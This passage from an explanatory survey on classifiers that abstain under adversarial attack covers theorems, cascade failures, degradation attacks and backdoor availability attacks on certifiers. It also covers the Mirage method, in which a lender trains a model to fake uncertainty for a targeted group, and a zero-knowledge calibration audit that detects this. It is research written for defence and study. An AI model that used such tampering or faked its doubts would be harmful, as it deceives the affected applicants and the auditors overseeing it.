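Suppose an attacker has moved an input by at most ε/2. The search covers points within ε/2 of the altered input. These include the original, which the detector accepts, so the search always finds something. Whatever it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector never accepts a wrong class within that distance, so the answer is correct. For the same reason, a code that can detect a certain number of transmission errors can correct half as many.

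Conversely, a classifier that withstands changes of ε/2 becomes a detector for changes of ε if it rejects every input that has a differently classified neighbour within ε/2. A GloRo Net does roughly this, but it also rejects some inputs that have no such neighbour because it cannot certify them. The drawback of the conversion is that the detector also rejects unaltered inputs close to a decision boundary.

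The proof ignores computing time. For a neural network, searching a neighbourhood for an accepted input is usually intractable, so nobody can turn a good detector into a practical classifier this way. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative, because researchers don't know how to gain robustness by spending more computation on each input. Robustness seems to be limited by a lack of training data, and the construction needs no extra data.

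Tramèr used the theorem to check the published claims for 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied that a slow classifier could be far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% accuracy against changes of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of 1.45. The best classifier reached 30%. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not attacks designed to evade them, and later attacks broke several of the detectors.

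Results from certified methods closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier reached 39% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and a certified detector reached 37% against changes twice as large. Abstention thus roughly doubles the size of attack a system can handle, which is a useful but modest improvement.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can move an input only a limited distance. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can move the network's internal representation of an input any distance, but only along a random direction. Abstention makes a much bigger difference against this attacker.

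A classifier that never abstains must divide the whole space among its classes, so at least one class fills no more than half of any large ball. For nearly every example of that class, an attacker who moves it along a random line can reach a wrong answer with a probability of almost one half. Balcan and colleagues' classifier copies the label of the nearest training example if it is within a distance τ, and otherwise returns "don't know". To succeed, the attacker's line must pass within τ of a training example from another class. In n dimensions, the chance of this for one training example at distance D is roughly (cτ/D)ⁿ⁻¹, where c is a constant. If cτ/D is 0.1 and n is 10, the chance is one in a billion. But a small τ also makes the classifier abstain more often on honest inputs.

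### When attackers can send anything

Spammers trying to get an explicit picture past a filter can make large changes to it, such as covering part of it with a coloured rectangle. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee that holds for any test inputs, including images altered this way.

To be protected from attackers, a classifier must be able to abstain, because the training data may not show how to label a very unusual input. It must also receive a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it chooses which to refuse. Otherwise an attacker who finds one input that it misclassifies can send that input a thousand times, and each copy looks ordinary by itself.

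The Rejectron algorithm trains a classifier h in the usual way. It then looks for another classifier from the same family that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on a large share of the test batch. It abstains on every input where the two disagree, and repeats the search until no large disagreement remains.

The courier's records show a 12 kg parcel going by air and a 15 kg parcel going by sea. Suppose h puts the weight limit at 13.5 kg, the true limit is 12.5 kg, and an attacker floods the firm with 13 kg parcels. A limit of 12.5 kg fits the records equally well and would send all these parcels by sea, so Rejectron refuses to classify them. If only one parcel in 10,000 weighed between 12 and 15 kg, Rejectron would classify it, accepting a few errors in return for fewer refusals. El-Yaniv and Wiener's perfect selective classifier would still refuse to classify a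 13 kg parcel, however rare such parcels were.

With n training examples, n test inputs and a family of rules with VC dimension d, the following limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

√(2d · log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n

The bound applies separately to the share of the batch that Rejectron gets wrong and the share of the original, honest inputs that it refuses. It holds even if the attacker knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm. For weight limits, d = 1, so with δ = 0.05 each share is at most 5.4% with 10,000 examples and below 0.7% with a million. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that errors and refusals cannot in general shrink faster than √(d/n), whereas errors in ordinary learning shrink at a rate of about d/n.

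Refusals in the altered batch cannot be limited in this way, because an attacker who replaces every input may leave none worth answering. The theorem also assumes that some rule in the family is always correct and stays correct. If the best rule errs on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee errors and refusals below about √η, ignoring constants. For an η of 1%, that is 10%. The method also needs inputs in batches, so it suits a filter that reviews a day's pictures together but not an aircraft, which cannot wait for a batch.

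### What refusals cost

Al Makdah and colleagues prove that if a classifier abstains over a wider region while its decision boundary stays fixed, its error falls on altered inputs and rises on ordinary ones. They count an abstention as an error on an ordinary input, because the classifier has failed to do its job, but not on an altered input, because the attack has failed.

Suppose the top strokes of 1s and 7s follow bell curves centred at −1 and +1, the boundary is at 0, and an attacker can shift every stroke by 0.5 towards the other digit.

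| | Never abstain | Abstain between −0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits misread | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary digits refused | 0% | 24.2% |
| Error on ordinary digits | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Error on altered digits | 30.9% | 15.9% |

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't mean that abstaining causes misreadings. Here misreadings fall by more than half, and the increase in ordinary error is entirely refusals.

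Refusing altered inputs can cause problems too. If a car's classifier refuses to read a slightly dirty speed limit sign, the driver may need to take over. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) found that a measure that doesn't penalize such refusals can hide a serious weakness. A method called CCAT refused only 1.82% of unaltered MNIST digits and scored 75.5% against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. But changes of 0.02 or less could make it refuse 99.3% of the digits.

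Chen and colleagues propose charging for a refusal according to the size r of the change. A step charge is 1 if r is at most α₀ε and 0 above that. A ramp charge falls gradually:

(1 − r/ε)ᵗ

A wrong answer always has a loss of 1. The attacker picks the change that causes the largest loss, and the total robust loss is the average of these losses over the test examples. The idea is that a system should read a digit with a faint smudge but may decline to read one that someone has half erased.

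A classifier can avoid wrong answers under attack without making refusals easy to force. Suppose every genuine input is at least ¾ε from the decision boundary and the classifier refuses within ¼ε of it. If an attacker changes an input by up to ½ε, it stays outside the refusal zone and the classifier answers correctly. A larger change, up to ε, can move the input into the refusal zone but not past it, so the attacker can force a refusal but not a wrong answer.

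Chen and colleagues' method, CPR, searches near each input for a change that would alter the prediction, and refuses to answer if it finds one. The table gives the total robust loss on MNIST for changes of up to 0.3, where lower is better. TRADES is a way of training networks on altered inputs.

| Method | Only refusals of unaltered digits cost | Refusals cost up to a change of 0.03 | Ramp charge, t = 2 |
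|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 0.168 | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| TRADES with a confidence threshold | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.075 |
| CPR | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.133 |

The assessment of CCAT changes completely depending on how refusals are penalised. CPR does best under the step penalties but worse than the simple threshold under this ramp, which also penalises refusals of fairly large changes. On CIFAR-10, even the best version of CPR had a loss of about 0.43. CPR's search can also miss a harmful change, so its answers are not certified.

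### Passing refusals to another classifier

A cascade tries several certified classifiers in a fixed order, moving to the next when one cannot certify its prediction, and returns the first certified answer. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that the cascade's guarantee can fail even if every certificate is correct for the classifier that issued it.

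Suppose ε is 1 kg. Model A sends parcels of up to 13 kg by air and heavier ones by sea. Model B sends parcels of up to 11 kg by air and heavier ones by road. The cascade tries A first.

| Parcel | Model A | Model B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.9 kg | air, certified | road, not certified | air |
| 12.2 kg | air, not certified | road, certified | road |

Both of the cascade's answers are certified to stay the same under any change of up to 1 kg, yet a change of 0.3 kg switches the route. This happens because model A separated its two routes by refusing to answer between 12 and 14 kg, and model B answers in part of that range.

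Mangal and colleagues attacked 15 published cascades. One MNIST cascade gave correct, supposedly certified answers on 96% of the test digits, but only 11% withstood the attack. The best single model in that cascade had a valid certificate on 95.5%. The drop was smaller on CIFAR-10, from a claimed 57% to 50% for a typical cascade. The paper describes the cascades' accuracy under attack as almost always lower than the certified accuracy of their best single model, but in its table this is true of only seven of the 15.

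Voting can safely combine certified models. The ensemble certifies its leading class only if the certified votes for it outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one rival. Only uncertified models can change their answers when the input is altered slightly, so even if they all switched to the same rival, the leader would still win. Mangal and colleagues found it hard to gain much from this on realistic data, because the models must differ but still agree often enough.

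### Forcing a system to abstain

An attacker who cannot make a classifier give a wrong answer may settle for making it abstain. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* shows that any defence that checks local robustness at run time is vulnerable to this, even if the check is exact.

The classifier that switches from air to sea at 13 kg certifies its answers against changes of up to 1 kg, so it answers for a genuine parcel of 11.5 kg. If an attacker raises the reading to 12.3 kg, the prediction is still air, which is correct, but the reading is now within 1 kg of the boundary, so the system refuses to answer. Genuine parcels are safe from this attack only if they are more than 2 kg from the boundary, twice the distance that protects them from a wrong answer, and tighter bounds on the scores would not change that.

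Attackers can also tamper with a classifier during training. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, designed two attacks that plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness triggered by a particular pattern in the input. The attacks greatly reduce the share of predictions that the system can certify, so most of the work moves to the fallback. A fallback that can handle 1% of cases may fail if it receives 50%. The later version of the paper, *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2023), notes that the fallback usually costs more, may need a human operator and may not produce a prediction at all.

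Conflicting safety constraints should give attackers a similar opening. This is an inference from the definition of forewarning, and none of these papers tests it. A wrapper that meets forewarning has to return ⊥ wherever the constraints conflict, so an attacker who can submit inputs that trigger the conflict can make it abstain. A rival of the courier could book hundreds of parcels as next-day batteries, whatever was in them. The attacker would need to know the rules but not the network. If the wrapper has to search a long list of alternatives before it can return ⊥, these inputs would also be the slowest to process.

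An attacker cannot force a classifier to abstain for lack of a safe output if its constraints are realizable, meaning that every input has at least one safe output. The ACAS Xu rules used to test the self-correcting layer are realizable, so no intruder aircraft could make the layer abstain by flying a particular way.

### When an institution fakes its doubts

The owner of a model can abuse abstention as well. A lender that wants to avoid certain applicants could label them "uncertain" and send them through a long review until they give up. Regulators would find few outright rejections. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) showed how to do this and proposed an audit to catch it.

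Their attack, Mirage, trains the model normally on most people. For the targeted group, it trains the model to spread its probabilities almost evenly while leaving the correct class slightly ahead. With C classes and an advantage g, the targets are

correct class: g + (1 − g)/C; every other class: (1 − g)/C

With two classes and g = 0.2, these are 60% and 40%. The lender can then set a threshold such as 80% and refuse to decide on anyone in the group. The predictions hardly change, so an audit of accuracy would not detect this. The lender also still has a good private estimate of who would repay.

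The audit tests calibration instead. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. After the attack, more than 60% of the predictions made with 60% confidence are right. In the table, arrows point from values before Mirage to values after it, and calibration errors are in percentage points.

| Task | Targeted group | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the group | Average calibration error | Error in the targeted bin |
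|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a loan be repaid? | under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan | 91.7% → 91.8% | 93.6% → 93.7% | 0.9 → 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Is income above $50,000? | married, in professional jobs | 85.0% → 84.9% | 76.3% → 76.3% | 1.1 → 2.3 | 9.2 |
| Age group from a photograph | white men | 56.9% → 57.0% | 61.7% → 61.8% | 6.7 → 17.3 | 32.9 |
| Type of object (CIFAR-100) | willows | 84.0% → 83.9% | 92.0% → 92.2% | 6.6 → 18.2 | 58.5 |

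The single bin is more revealing than the average, which barely moves for loans and incomes. Willows alone can't explain the jump in the average for CIFAR-100, because they make up only 1% of the images, and changing the model's confidence in them could shift the average by at most two points. Mirage must have changed the model's confidence in other images too, which made the attack easier to detect.

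A dishonest lender could report false confidence figures to the auditor, and an honest one may not want to hand over its model. Rabanser and colleagues solve both problems with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing anything else about it. The lender first commits to its model, which fixes the model without disclosing it. The lender then proves that this model produced each prediction on a set of reference cases, that each prediction is in the right bin, and that the totals are correct. The auditor learns only whether every bin's error is below an agreed limit.

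Proving that the predictions came from the committed model would not be enough without the calibration test. Rabanser and colleagues show that anyone can change a network's scores in a chosen region and leave them unchanged elsewhere, so the doctored model is still a valid network.

The proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 MB of communication per reference case for the loan model, and 0.73 seconds and 4.8 MB for the income model. For the face model, it would take an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 GB per photograph, so an audit with 1,000 photographs would take nearly four days.

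The audit can find tampering only if the reference cases include enough of the targeted people, and detection became steadily less reliable as the researchers removed such cases. If the lender supplies the reference cases, the auditor has to trust that they are representative. A lender can also make the attack harder to detect by lowering the model's confidence less, but the targeted group is then harder to separate from everyone else. A model may be badly calibrated by accident, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of intent.

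Passing the audit does not prove good faith either. If a lender collected very little information about a group, its model would have low but well-calibrated confidence in its predictions for that group. The model would pass the audit, and the lender could still refuse to decide on those applicants.

A refusal based on conflicting rules would be harder to fake. The institution would have to write rules that conflict for the people it wants to exclude, and an auditor could read those rules.
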